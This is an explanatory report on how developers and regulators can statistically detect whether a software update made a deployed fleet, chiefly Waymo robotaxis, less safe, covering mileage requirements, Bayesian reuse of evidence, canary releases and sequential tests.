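# Detecting whether a software update made a deployed AI fleet less safe

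## What a safety regression is and why it is hard to see

A safety regression is a rise in the risk of harm that a new software version causes in a product already in use. The term comes from software engineering, where a regression is a fault that a change introduces into something that used to work. This report covers AI systems that developers keep changing after people have started to rely on them: robotaxis, which drive with nobody behind the wheel; cars with driver assistance, which steer and brake while a human supervises; and chatbots, which run on the developer's servers. A fleet is all the copies of one such system that receive software from the same developer. A version is a specific software release on specified hardware.

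Much of the public evidence concerns Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which had counted 270 million autonomous miles by September 2026 (Waymo, 2026). US robotaxi companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but not how far their cars drove. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues wrote that they knew of no company other than Waymo, their employer, that had published both figures for researchers by December 2025.

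### How an update reaches the fleet

An over-the-air update is a software change that a developer sends to its vehicles remotely. *Software Updates for Large-Scale Autonomous Vehicles Deployment* (Bhattacharjee and Shi, 2025) describes the usual process. Engineers first build a release, which includes maps, sensor calibrations, trained models and driving policies as well as code. These parts have to match one another, so they should be shipped together. Engineers then test the release, starting with unit tests, which check small pieces of code. In replay, they run recorded sensor data through the new software and compare its outputs with those of the old software. In simulation, they run it through millions of synthetic traffic scenes. In shadow mode, the new software runs on cars in real traffic without controlling them.

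Testing updates can take a long time even for simple systems. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) covers five updates to two driver-assistance functions, adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. The updates could combine into eleven new configurations. The full set of 224 tests took 59 hours of simulation for each configuration, or 27 days for all eleven if run one after another. Developers can run simulations in parallel, but they still have to choose what to simulate, and a change in one module can disrupt another. Bhattacharjee and Shi give the example of a new pedestrian classifier that alters the timing of messages to the planning software, which in turn changes the car's path.

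The developer then sends the release to a small group of cars, a step called a canary release, and watches them before widening the rollout to one city and then to several. Cars can install an update only while parked and with enough charge, so updating a large fleet can take days or weeks, with old and new versions on the road at the same time. If something goes wrong, the developer can halt the rollout, return the fleet to an earlier version (a rollback), or send out a correction ahead of the normal schedule (a hotfix). A rollback can be quick if the car keeps its previous software on a spare partition, but it also brings back any faults that prompted the update.

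Waymo holds a formal readiness review before it releases a safety-relevant software update, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle (*Safe to Deploy*, Waymo, 2025). *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the review's twelve criteria. One criterion includes comparing the new release's predicted collision performance with that of earlier releases, so the search for regressions starts before any passenger rides with the new software. The reviewers also decide how fast to roll out the release, its maximum mileage, and the share of miles in each city.

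*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), whose framework BMW applied to its Personal Pilot L3 system, gives three reasons why monitoring has to continue after deployment. Developers may have overlooked a scenario, real roads may differ from their assumptions, and the mix of hazards may change over time, possibly because automated cars have joined the traffic.

### Three kinds of regression

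The plainest kind is a rise in overall risk, where the fleet causes more harm per mile than it did before.

An overall improvement can also hide a regression in one kind of situation. Suppose a fleet has 40 injury crashes over a given distance on the old version, one of them in a construction zone. Over the same distance and the same number of construction zones, the new version has 30, three of them in construction zones. Total crashes have fallen by a quarter, while crashes in construction zones have tripled. The total hides that increase, and even someone who checks construction zones separately will find only a rise from one crash to three, which could easily be chance. Waymo's August 2025 release had a regression of this sort, which led some cars to move off before a stopped school bus had withdrawn its stop arm. Favarò and colleagues argue that a developer needs both aggregate statistics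 and checks on behaviour in single events, and the construction-zone example supports them.

The remaining kind comes from changes in how people behave. A driver-assistance update may steer more smoothly, pass every test, and still lead to more crashes because drivers come to trust it and watch the road less. A chatbot update may give better answers and so lead users to ask it questions they should take to a doctor. Favarò and colleagues list "reasonably foreseeable misuse" among the causes of hazard that a developer should analyse before release. Such misuse is hard to foresee because replay uses recordings of people who had not yet encountered the new version, and their habits may change only after weeks of using it.

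### Rates, false alarms and power

Six terms come up in any attempt to measure a regression, and a hypothetical fleet can illustrate all of them. With the old software, the fleet had two injury crashes per million miles, a rate its developer knows well from long experience.

*Exposure* is the amount of use in which an event could have happened, such as the two million miles a fleet has driven on its new version. The *event rate* is the number of events divided by the exposure, so six injury crashes in those two million miles make a rate of three per million miles. The *rate ratio* is the new version's rate divided by the old version's. If the old rate was two per million miles, the ratio is 1.5, and any ratio above 1 means the rate has risen. A *confounder* is something other than the update that changed at the same time and also affects the event rate, such as winter rains that began the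 week the new version went out.

A *false alarm* is a finding that a version is worse when it is not. If the developer rolls back at six crashes and the update changed nothing, chance alone will trigger the rollback about 21% of the time. *Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects a regression of a given size when one exists. If the true rate has risen to three per million, the six-crash rule will catch the rise about 55% of the time. Raising the threshold to eight crashes cuts false alarms to about 5% but also cuts power to about 26%. (These figures assume that crashes occur independently and at a steady rate.) A developer who wants fewer false alarms without losing power needs to collect more miles or count a more frequent kind of event.

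Miles are not always the right measure of exposure. For behaviour around school buses, the relevant measure is how often the cars encountered one, and NHTSA demanded that number from Waymo for every vehicle in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Crash comparisons can also mislead when the units differ. Scanlon and colleagues criticise studies that compare a robotaxi's rate of crashed vehicles with national figures for crashes, since one crash may involve several vehicles.

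### What counts as a new version

Comparing an old version with a new one requires deciding where one ends and the other begins, but according to Scanlon and colleagues, nobody has settled how large a change makes a new version. If every small release counts, each may be replaced before it has driven enough miles for any statistical test. Counting only large changes groups many releases into one "version", and the average can hide a bad release. Bhattacharjee and Shi recommend frequent small updates because a large release makes it harder to find the change that caused a fault, but this practice also leaves each release with fewer miles. Scanlon and colleagues suggest other ways to divide the record, such as blocks of equal mileage or a rolling window over recent driving. These provide enough data to test for a trend but no longer isolate a single release.

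Software is only part of what determines how the fleet behaves. Favarò and colleagues define a configuration as the hardware and software together, on a particular vehicle, for a particular use such as ride-hailing. In its 2025 letter to Waymo, NHTSA also included data and any related systems "on or off the vehicle", and it asked how Waymo changes the interface for remote assistance. A log that listed only releases of driving code could miss changes that affect where the cars go and in what weather. In spring 2026, for example, Waymo found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads. It had no finished remedy, so it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

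The definition also determines how much of the old record still counts. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, observe that assessors tend to reuse earlier evidence in full or discard it entirely, and they propose giving it partial credit. In their worked example, the season changes and the software stays the same. An assessor who is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter can count 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios as about 120 summer ones.

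*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao et al., 2020) gives an example in which the old version of a system needed 69 million fatality-free miles to support a safety claim. The new version needed about 170 million to support the same claim, even though the assessor was 80% confident that it was the safer of the two. The case for the old version rested partly on confidence that its engineers had met their safety goal. For the new version, the assessor had only the weaker belief that it was probably an improvement, and a cautious assessor has to allow for the 20% chance that it was not. At 99% confidence, there is a range in which the old miles are enough and the new version needs none of its own. The value of the old record therefore depends heavily on how sure the assessor already is that the update did no harm, which is what the assessment is meant to establish.

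### Three difficulties

Serious events are rare, so an increase in them can take months to show up. Scanlon and colleagues put US road deaths in 2024 at 1.20 per 100 million miles. Waymo's total passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and reached 270 million by September 2026, an average of a little under three million a week. At the national rate, a fleet driving three million miles a week would have one death about every 28 weeks. If an update doubled that risk, the first death would still take about 14 weeks on average, and the developer would probably have replaced the version by then. The national rate covers all kinds of roads and drivers, so these figures give only a sense of scale.

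The fleet's exposure also keeps changing, and new territory can be riskier. In autumn 2026, Waymo (2026) announced that it would add nearly 250 square miles across five cities within a week. Scanlon and colleagues describe a San Francisco robotaxi service whose early test areas had a lower crash rate than the county as a whole. After its commercial launch, the cars moved into denser districts, and the expected crash rate for ordinary traffic on their routes rose to more than 30% above the county's. That fleet could have appeared to regress even with unchanged software. Restrictions also change exposure. In June 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving as an interim measure after finding that its cars might enter closed freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA (2026). Every later crash rate was therefore based on a different mix of roads.

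Other factors that affect safety can change at the same time as the update, such as when winter comes, schools go back or a city digs up its main roads. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) points out that changes in operating conditions are harder to identify than software updates because they have no version number or date. The developer can also introduce some of these factors. When the people who approve a release also set its mileage limits and choose its cities, they may start it where they trust it most. This is sensible risk management, but it means the new version's first miles may be its easiest, in which case a simple comparison with the old version will make it look safer than it is.

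### Who has to decide what

A developer often has to decide within days whether to pause a rollout, restrict the service, write a hotfix or roll back. It can act on weak evidence because an unnecessary pause does relatively little harm. Favarò and colleagues report that a single event has been enough for Waymo to block a release or restrict one already on the road.

A regulator can investigate or require a remedy without proof of a regression, because dangerous behaviour may be a defect even if every earlier version behaved the same way. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation in January 2026 after one Waymo car struck a child near a school. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation on the basis of one incident, reasoning that others were likely because the fleet drove about two million miles a week. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November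 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" after two incidents (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo said that one of them, in a construction zone, involved no collision or injury. After a recall, a regulator asks whether the new software is better than the old, which is much closer to the developer's question. NHTSA examines this question in a recall query, such as the one it opened into Waymo's school-bus fix (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*, 2026).

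Different kinds of evidence suit different parts of this problem. Developers can use statistical theory to work out in advance how large a regression must be for them to detect it over a given mileage. If they choose at random which cars get the update first, weather and territory will tend to affect both groups alike. Without random assignment, analysts can compare versions in ordinary service and adjust for the differences they have data on. Hard braking, near misses and simulated crashes provide more data than real crashes do, but they are useful only if they rise and fall with real harm. Incident reports can reveal a kind of failure that nobody was counting. Recall records and documented cases sometimes identify the release and the cause, but they cover only regressions that someone has already found.

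## How many miles it takes to detect a change in risk

The mileage needed to detect a regression depends mainly on how often the event happens and how much its rate has risen. A large robotaxi fleet can detect a doubling in injury crashes within about two months. It would need years to detect a doubling in deaths and more than a century to detect a 20% rise.

### The Poisson model

Statisticians usually model rare events with the Poisson distribution. It applies when each mile has the same small chance of an event and one event does not make another more likely. If the rate is λ events per mile, a fleet that drives *m* miles will have λ*m* events on average. The chance of exactly *k* events is e^(−λm) × (λm)^k / k!.

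In a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) is the square root of the average. A fleet that averages nine crashes over some distance will often have between six and twelve, and one that averages 900 will often have between 870 and 930. Chance can often shift the smaller count by up to a third, but the larger one by only about 3%. Waymo uses the Poisson distribution to calculate the margins of error on its published crash rates.

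Real crashes do not fit the model perfectly, since one storm can cause several in an evening. If this clustering doubles the variance of the counts, a test needs about twice as many events to keep the same error rates. The figures below do not account for clustering, so they are optimistic.

### Comparing two versions

Suppose the old and new versions have each driven *m* miles, with event rates of λ and *r*λ, where *r* is the rate ratio. On average, the old version will have λ*m* events and the new one *r*λ*m*. The chance that a given event happened on the new version is therefore *r*λ*m* / (λ*m* + *r*λ*m*) = *r*/(1+*r*). The base rate λ cancels out, so the analyst can run the test without knowing it.

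If the update changed nothing, each event is equally likely to fall on either version, like a coin toss. If it doubled the risk, two-thirds of the events will fall on the new version. The analyst now only has to decide whether the coin is biased, which is a standard binomial test. With *p* = *r*/(1+*r*), the total number of events needed is approximately:

n = [ (1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1−p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

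The 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, because a normally distributed value is more than 1.645 standard deviations above its average 5% of the time. The 0.842 sets the power at 80%, because such a value is more than 0.842 standard deviations below its average 20% of the time. The test is one-sided, so it checks only for a rise.

To detect a doubling of risk, the formula gives 54 events across both versions. The developer would raise the alarm if at least 34 of them happened on the new version. Because the number of crashes must be whole, this rule doesn't meet the targets exactly, and has a false-alarm rate of about 4% and power of about 77%. At a base rate of one event per million miles, each version has to drive about 18 million miles, which gives 18 events on the old version and 36 on the new one if the risk has doubled.

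Smaller rises in risk take far more driving to detect. A 50% rise takes about 150 events, or 61 million miles per version. A 20% rise moves *p* only from 0.5 to 0.545, so detecting it takes about 750 events, or 340 million miles per version. Halving a small rise nearly quadruples the number of events needed.

The two versions do not have to drive equal distances. If the old version has a long record, most of the uncertainty comes from the new version's few crashes. Waymo makes a similar point with an example comparing its cars, which had 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, with human drivers. Once the human data cover more than 100 million miles, adding more barely narrows the margin of error.

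A developer that knows the old crash rate exactly can detect a doubling from one crash per million miles after just over nine million miles on the new version. It would raise the alarm at 15 crashes, compared with about nine expected at the old rate. Knowing the old rate halves the mileage needed, but the old record comes from earlier months and possibly from different roads. Running both versions at once avoids that problem but can take longer. If a tenth of the fleet has the new version, those cars still need about nine million miles, and they collect them at a tenth of the full fleet's pace.

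### What a current fleet can detect

Waymo's cars had driven 220.6 million miles in its five main service areas by the end of March 2026, according to its city totals, and Waymo reported 271.3 million by the end of June. That is about 3.9 million miles a week. Waymo has also reported "over 4 million miles weekly".

The table below assumes that the fleet drives four million miles a week. It uses Waymo's crash rates up to June 2026 and the national death rate that Scanlon and colleagues give for 2024. The times assume that the new version runs on the whole fleet and that the old version has already driven the same distance.

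| Event | Rate per million miles | Miles per version to detect a doubling | Time | Miles per version to detect a 20% rise | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical event | 1 | 18 million | 4.5 weeks | 340 million | 1.6 years |
| Any injury (Waymo) | 0.67 | 27 million | 7 weeks | 510 million | 2.4 years |
| Any airbag deployed (Waymo) | 0.29 | 62 million | 16 weeks | 1.2 billion | 5.6 years |
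| Death (US average) | 0.012 | 1.5 billion | 7 years | 28 billion | 135 years |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 0.01 | 1.8 billion | 9 years | 34 billion | 160 years |

Waymo's rate for serious injuries rests on only about three crashes, so the last row is very rough.

A version also has to stay in service long enough to drive these distances. Waymo publishes its mileage by location, not by release, so outsiders must guess how long each version lasts. If a version runs on the whole fleet for six weeks, it drives 24 million miles. That is nearly enough to detect a doubling in injury crashes, but the same test would miss a 20% rise about 87% of the time.

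A bigger fleet would make changes in risk detectable sooner. According to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027. If mileage grew in proportion, Waymo could detect a doubling in injury crashes in under two weeks. Detecting a 20% rise would still take about six months, and detecting a doubling in deaths would take about a year and a half.

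A change in risk is harder to detect in safer cars, because they have fewer crashes to count. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, detecting a doubling in crashes would take less than five million miles per software version, compared with 27 million at Waymo's own rate.

Regressions confined to one situation are even harder to detect. If an update doubles a kind of crash that makes up a tenth of the total, total crashes rise by 10%. At one crash per million miles, detecting that rise takes about 1.3 billion miles per version. Counting only the affected kind of crash cuts this to 180 million, but the developer has to know which kind to count. If it checks ten kinds separately, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, it has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Some kinds of crash are also very rare. Waymo's cars had seven crashes that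 injured a pedestrian in 271 million miles, and at that rate, detecting a doubling would take about 700 million miles per version.

These calculations assume that the developer runs the test once, at the end. A developer that checks every day needs a test designed for continuous checking, because repeating the one-time test would raise too many false alarms. The developer can also detect a change sooner by counting a more frequent event, such as hard braking.

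### What zero events can show

Often a new version has had no serious events at all. The rule of three still puts an upper limit on its risk. If a fleet has driven *m* miles without an event, its event rate is below 3/*m* per mile with 95% confidence. This is because a fleet with a true rate of λ events per mile has an e^(−λ*m*) chance of having no events in *m* miles, and that chance falls to 5% when λ*m* is about 3. At any higher rate, the fleet would have had at least one event more than 95% of the time.

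After 24 million miles without a death, a fleet's death rate could still be as high as 12.5 per 100 million miles, about ten times the national average. Ruling out a rate twice the national average takes 125 million miles without a death. Even a fleet whose death rate matches the national average has only a 22% chance of driving that far without one.

A single death is also weak statistical evidence that the update raised the risk. At the national rate, a fleet has about a 25% chance of at least one death in 24 million miles. Investigators may still learn from the crash that the software has a dangerous fault.

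The best-known statement of the mileage problem is *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock (2016). They calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. With no deaths at all, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles, which is the rule of three applied to that rate. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing with 80% power that the cars' death rate was 20% lower than the human rate would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on general release.

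Their timescales depended on the small fleets of the day. Google's fleet, later Waymo's, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015. In the commentary *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) noted that 10,000 cars could cover the required fatality-free miles in six weeks. Waymo has since driven almost 275 million miles, and it reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

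Updates are harder to compare, because an update may change the risk by only a few per cent, which takes far more miles to detect than a gap of 82%. Waymo's 271 million miles are also spread over many versions. Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as known exactly, and warned that allowing for uncertainty in it would require even more miles. When an analyst compares two versions of the same software, both rates are uncertain. This is one reason the table gives 28 billion miles per version for a 20% rise in deaths, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 11 billion for a 20% fall.

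### Carrying evidence forward from earlier versions

If a fleet cannot drive enough miles on one version, an analyst can also use data from earlier versions. Analysts usually do this with Bayesian statistics, starting with a belief about the rate, called a prior, and revising it as data come in.

The gamma distribution is a convenient prior for Poisson counts. Its two parameters work like a number of past events, *a*, and the miles in which they happened, *b*. If the new version has *x* events in *m* miles, the new estimate of the rate is (*a* + *x*)/(*b* + *m*). To give the old record less weight, the analyst multiplies both *a* and *b* by a discount *w* between 0 and 1.

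Suppose the old version had 40 injury crashes in 60 million miles, or 0.67 per million, and the new version has had 24 in 24 million miles, or 1.0 per million. If the analyst ignores the old record, the estimate for the new version is 1.0. With a quarter of the old record (*w* = 0.25), the estimate is 0.87, and with all of it, 0.76. If the developer's limit were 0.8, the release would pass with the full old record but fail with a quarter of it or none.

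Giving the old version's miles full credit assumes that the update left the crash rate unchanged. If the rate rose, the old version's good record hides the increase, and a longer record hides it for longer. Using the old record as a benchmark is therefore a safer way to detect an increase than pooling it with the new data. In this example, a direct comparison gives mild evidence of an increase. If the update had not changed the crash rate, the new version would have 24 or more of the 64 crashes about 8% of the time.

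A developer can base the discount on its own history. If crash rates barely moved over the last twenty updates, it has some reason to trust most of the old record for the next one. That reasoning fails if the next update is a different kind of change, such as a new set of sensors or a retrained driving model.

Scanlon and colleagues describe a related proposal that uses the fleet's whole record but gives recent miles more weight. If every release drives 24 million miles and each past release counts half as much as the one that replaced it, all the past releases together are worth at most another 24 million miles, however long the company has been operating. This limits the damage from outdated evidence, but also how much the analyst can gain from past releases.

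### Conservative Bayesian inference

A gamma prior requires the assessor to assign a probability to every possible crash rate. Zhao and colleagues argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that assessors rarely have such detailed beliefs. With few or no crashes, the details they had to make up can determine the result. Zhao and colleagues instead propose conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs that they can defend. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable answer.

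In the first case, an assessor is evaluating a single software version. The assessor is 90% confident that the car meets its engineers' goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers, measured by deaths, and wants to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human. In the worst case, the assessor assigns the remaining 10% probability to the car being only slightly more dangerous than a human driver, because a death-free record is least able to rule out such a car. That car would have about a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death. A death-free record over this distance therefore reduces the assessor's doubt from 10% to about 5%, which is enough to meet the 95% target.

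Kalra and Paddock's method does not use prior confidence and requires 275 million miles for the same claim. Conservative inference can also require more miles than this. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence in the engineering goal needs 476 million.

The same approach explains why an update after those 69 million miles needs about 170 million miles of its own when the assessor is only 80% confident in the update. The worst-case prior puts 70% of the belief on both versions meeting the goal and 10% on both being slightly too dangerous. The other 20% is on the old version being almost perfect and the update making it slightly too dangerous.

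The old version's clean record is evidence against both versions being dangerous, but not against the update being harmful, because an almost perfect old version would also have had a clean record. Only miles driven by the new version can reduce the doubt about the update. Under the paper's formula, that takes roughly 160 million miles, even with the most helpful possible record from the old version.

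Beyond a certain point, more miles without a death on the old version increase the number of miles required. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case. An extremely long record of this kind is more likely if the old version was almost perfect than if it only met its goal, so it raises the probability that the update made a nearly perfect system less safe.

Greater confidence in the update reduces the miles required far more than a longer history does. An assessor who is 99% confident that the new version is no worse needs only about 19 million miles, and one who is 100% confident needs none. For a fleet driving four million miles a week, moving from 80% to 99% confidence cuts the wait from about 43 weeks to five. The assessor has to get this confidence from evidence such as simulation, replay and engineering review. If that confidence is misplaced, the new version will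 pass with far too few miles.

The method is also better suited to approving a version than to detecting a regression, because it tests the new version against a fixed limit. If the old version was 100 times safer than a human driver and the new one is only twice as safe as a human, the risk of death has risen fiftyfold, yet the new version still meets the limit. The method also requires far more miles once a death occurs. With the same 90% confidence in the engineering goal, supporting a rate of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death takes 3.9 billion miles. With a uniform prior instead, which treats all rates as equally likely, it takes 1.15 billion.

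### When the risk depends on where the cars drive

The methods so far give each version a single crash rate, even though the same car may be safe on a quiet road and much less safe in heavy city traffic. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, argues that this is a fundamental weakness of such methods, including conservative Bayesian inference.

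Popov's model separately estimates the share of miles that the cars drive in each condition and the crash rate in that condition. The overall rate is the sum of each condition's crash rate multiplied by its share of the miles. Suppose a fleet has 0.5 crashes per million miles on easy roads and 3 per million on hard ones. If it drives 80% of its miles on easy roads, its overall rate is 1.0 per million. If it expands into a new district and easy roads drop to 60% of its miles, the overall rate rises to 1.5. Separate estimates would show that the increase came from the change in roads, because the crash rate on each type of road stayed the same.

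The two estimates can also come from different data, with a single car's mix of roads and weather taken from its own trips and the crash rate for each condition taken from the whole fleet. Popov proposes updating these estimates continuously, because waiting a year or more for a periodic safety review leaves people exposed to the risk. A developer could then warn or recall only the cars whose routes make them too dangerous.

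Popov demonstrated the method on invented examples because the crash databases from the United States, Britain and Germany lacked the necessary detail. The method was built to track changes in driving conditions, not in software. To apply it to an update, an analyst would have to estimate the crash rate in every condition again for the new version, or reuse the old estimates with less weight. Splitting the miles by condition also leaves fewer crashes in each group. In the example above, detecting a doubling of the crash rate on easy roads would take 36 million easy miles per version. Easy roads make up 60% of the fleet's driving, so it would have to drive 60 million miles in total on each version.

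## Staged rollouts as experiments

If a developer randomly picks which cars get an update first and keeps comparable cars on the old version, the rollout becomes an experiment that compares the two versions on the same days and in the same cities. Web companies have worked out the statistics of such experiments in detail, and most of the mathematics also applies to cars. But cars crash so rarely that a small test group can reveal only frequent faults or very large increases in risk.

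### How a canary release works

The name comes from the canaries that miners once took underground to warn them of toxic gas. A developer that runs a canary release as an experiment goes through five steps:

1. Draw a small share of the fleet at random, say 5%, and install the new version on those cars.
2. Draw a second random group and keep it on the old version. This group is the concurrent control.
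3. Choose the metrics to compare, such as crashes, hard braking and software restarts.
4. Set a stopping rule, which fixes how strong the evidence of a difference must be to end the test.
5. Roll back if the new version does worse. Otherwise, widen the release, usually in several stages.

The developer should choose the metrics and the stopping rule before it sees any data, or it may pick whichever measure makes the release look good.

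*Canary Release* (2014), a short guide for programmers, notes that some companies release updates first to their own employees, or to users who fit a certain profile, instead of a random sample. This will still reveal an obvious fault but may miss a subtle one, because employees may use the product differently from customers.

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a system that evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes to Google's services every day. For each change, the system compares the canary with the control on measures such as how often programs crash, and returns a pass or a fail. It needs at least five minutes of data, and a change fails if any check fails. The system tests only whether the canary is worse than the control, so a service that was already unhealthy can pass.

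The system also learns which oddities are normal for each service. Davidovič and Beyer warn that if engineers keep retrying a failed change, the system eventually treats the fault as normal and stops flagging it. A car developer that reruns a failed canary until it passes would make much the same mistake.

### Why random assignment matters

If a developer updates its whole fleet at once and compares crashes before and after, confounders such as winter rain can distort the result. The developer can adjust only for confounders it has thought of and has data on.

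In a randomised rollout, rain affects both groups. One group may still, by chance, include more of the cars that work the airport, but such chance differences are as likely to favour one version as the other, and the test's false-alarm rate already allows for them. This is true even of causes that nobody has measured, which is the main advantage over a before-and-after comparison.

If the new version's share of the fleet grows in stages, changes in driving conditions can bias the comparison between versions. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a week and has one crash per million miles in dry weather and three in storms, whichever version it runs. In a dry first week, the new version drives 10% of the miles. In a stormy second week, it drives half. In total, the new version has 16 crashes in six million miles and the old one has 24 in 14 million. In this example of Simpson's paradox,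 the new version's overall crash rate is more than 50% higher, even though the two are equally safe, because it drove most of its miles in storms.

*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system at Uber that avoids the paradox by keeping the control group the same size as the canary. In its example, the new feature goes to 1% of users on the first day, then 5%, 20% and 50%, with an equal control group each time, and finally to everyone. The analysis excludes the remaining users, who keep the old version. In the storm example, an equal control group would also have driven one million dry miles and five million stormy ones, and each group would have had 16 crashes.

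After choosing at random which cars to update, a car developer also has to preserve that randomisation. Cars install updates only while parked, so a developer that updates whichever cars are free will start with the ones that have the least work. Dispatchers can also undo the randomisation by sending the updated cars to easier districts.

### The peeking problem

Developers want to stop a bad release early, so they tend to check the results repeatedly. But the 5% false-alarm rate of an ordinary significance test holds only if the developer runs the test once. If the developer checks at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the rate rises to about 14%, and with ten checks it reaches about 19%. This happens because the measured difference between two equally good versions drifts up and down as data come in, and a developer who checks often is more likely to catch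 it at a high point.

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at Netflix did this. To measure the effect, it also reports a simulation of 100 comparisons between two identical versions, with a test after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests, each set to a 5% false-alarm rate, raised a false alarm in 64 and 57 of the 100 comparisons.

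A sequential test solves the problem with a stricter threshold, set so that if the versions are equally good, the chance of ever crossing it stays below 5% however long the test runs and however often anyone looks. In the same simulation, Lindon and colleagues' sequential test raised no false alarms. The 5% limit applies to a test of unlimited length, so the chance of a false alarm by the time the simulation ended was lower.

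### How Netflix detects a regression in seconds

One of Netflix's main measures is play delay, the time between a viewer pressing play and the video starting. Many earlier methods compared only averages, but two versions can have the same average delay while one has many more very long waits. Long waits matter most to viewers with slow connections, who may already be close to cancelling.

Lindon and colleagues therefore compare the whole distribution of wait times, using a condition called stochastic ordering. Let F(x) be the share of plays that start within x seconds. The new version passes if F_new(x) ≥ F_old(x) for every x. If 90% of plays start within two seconds on the old version and only 88% on the new one, the new version fails, even if its average wait is shorter. If the new version passes, its expected penalty is no higher than the old version's under any scoring rule where the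 penalty never falls as the wait grows. Engineers don't have to agree on how much worse a ten-second wait is than a five-second one.

The true curves are unknown, so the test draws a band around each observed curve. An ordinary band based on *n* observations extends √(ln(2/α) / 2*n*) above and below the curve, where α is the allowed error rate, and its guarantee holds for a single look. Lindon and colleagues use a *confidence sequence*, a band that contains the true curve at every moment of the test with probability 1 − α. Its half-width, from earlier work by Howard and Ramdas, is:

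ε = 0.85 × √[ (ln ln(e*n*) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / *n* ]

After 1,000 observations, with α at 5%, the ordinary band extends 4.3 percentage points above and below the estimated curve, and the confidence sequence extends 8.7. Narrowing the confidence sequence to 4.3 points takes about four times as much data, but it stays valid however often the developer checks the results. The developer raises an alarm as soon as the new version's band lies entirely below the old version's at any point on the curve.

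This rule can only raise an alarm, so if the two versions are identical, the test will usually run forever. Lindon and colleagues add a second stopping rule, based on a tolerance the developer chooses. Once the data rule out any harmful difference larger than the tolerance, the test ends and the release passes. The tolerance also sets a maximum length for the test. With a tolerance of five percentage points and α at 5%, their formula gives a maximum of about 52,000 observations per version.

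Some faults, such as an error message or a video that fails to start, happen at a recorded time but have no size to measure. For these, the test uses the waiting times between events. It assumes that each version's waiting times all come from one unchanging distribution, which can have any shape. This is a weaker assumption than the Poisson model makes.

Lindon and colleagues report two cases from Netflix, both with α at 1%. In one, a new version of an app lengthened play delays, and the test detected this after about 65 seconds. By 100 seconds, the estimated increase in the median delay was between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In the other, a bug stopped videos from playing on multiple devices. Successful starts were less frequent on the new version, and the test detected the change after about 11 seconds. Netflix's earlier method, which used ordinary tests, would have taken 30 minutes or more.

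The sequential test was fast because Netflix has so many plays to count. The same method would be impractical for crashes, because at Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, collecting 52,000 waiting times between crashes would take more than 75 billion miles per software version.

### A sequential test for crashes

Lindon and colleagues acknowledge that their method for counts is less suited to events that accumulate slowly, because the rate of use barely changes over a few seconds but goes up and down over weeks. For these events, they suggest looking at each version's share of the total. A storm that doubles the crash rate of both groups, for example, leaves each group's share of the crashes unchanged.

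A simple test of this kind works for vehicles. Suppose the two groups drive equal distances and the developer suspects that the update has doubled the risk. If it has, two-thirds of the crashes will happen on the new version. If the update changed nothing, half of them will. The developer keeps a running score for the evidence, starting at 1:

- A crash on the new version multiplies the score by (2/3) / (1/2) = 4/3.
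- A crash on the old version multiplies it by (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3.
- The alarm sounds when the score reaches 20.

After 15 crashes on the new version and three on the old, the score is (4/3)¹⁵ × (2/3)³, or about 22, which triggers the alarm. If the new version had crashed 14 times instead, the score would be about 17 and the test would continue.

The threshold of 20 keeps false alarms below 5%. If the versions are equally safe, each crash is equally likely to multiply the score by 4/3 or by 2/3, which average to 1. The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, because otherwise the game would favour the gambler. The developer can therefore update the score after every crash without raising the false-alarm rate.

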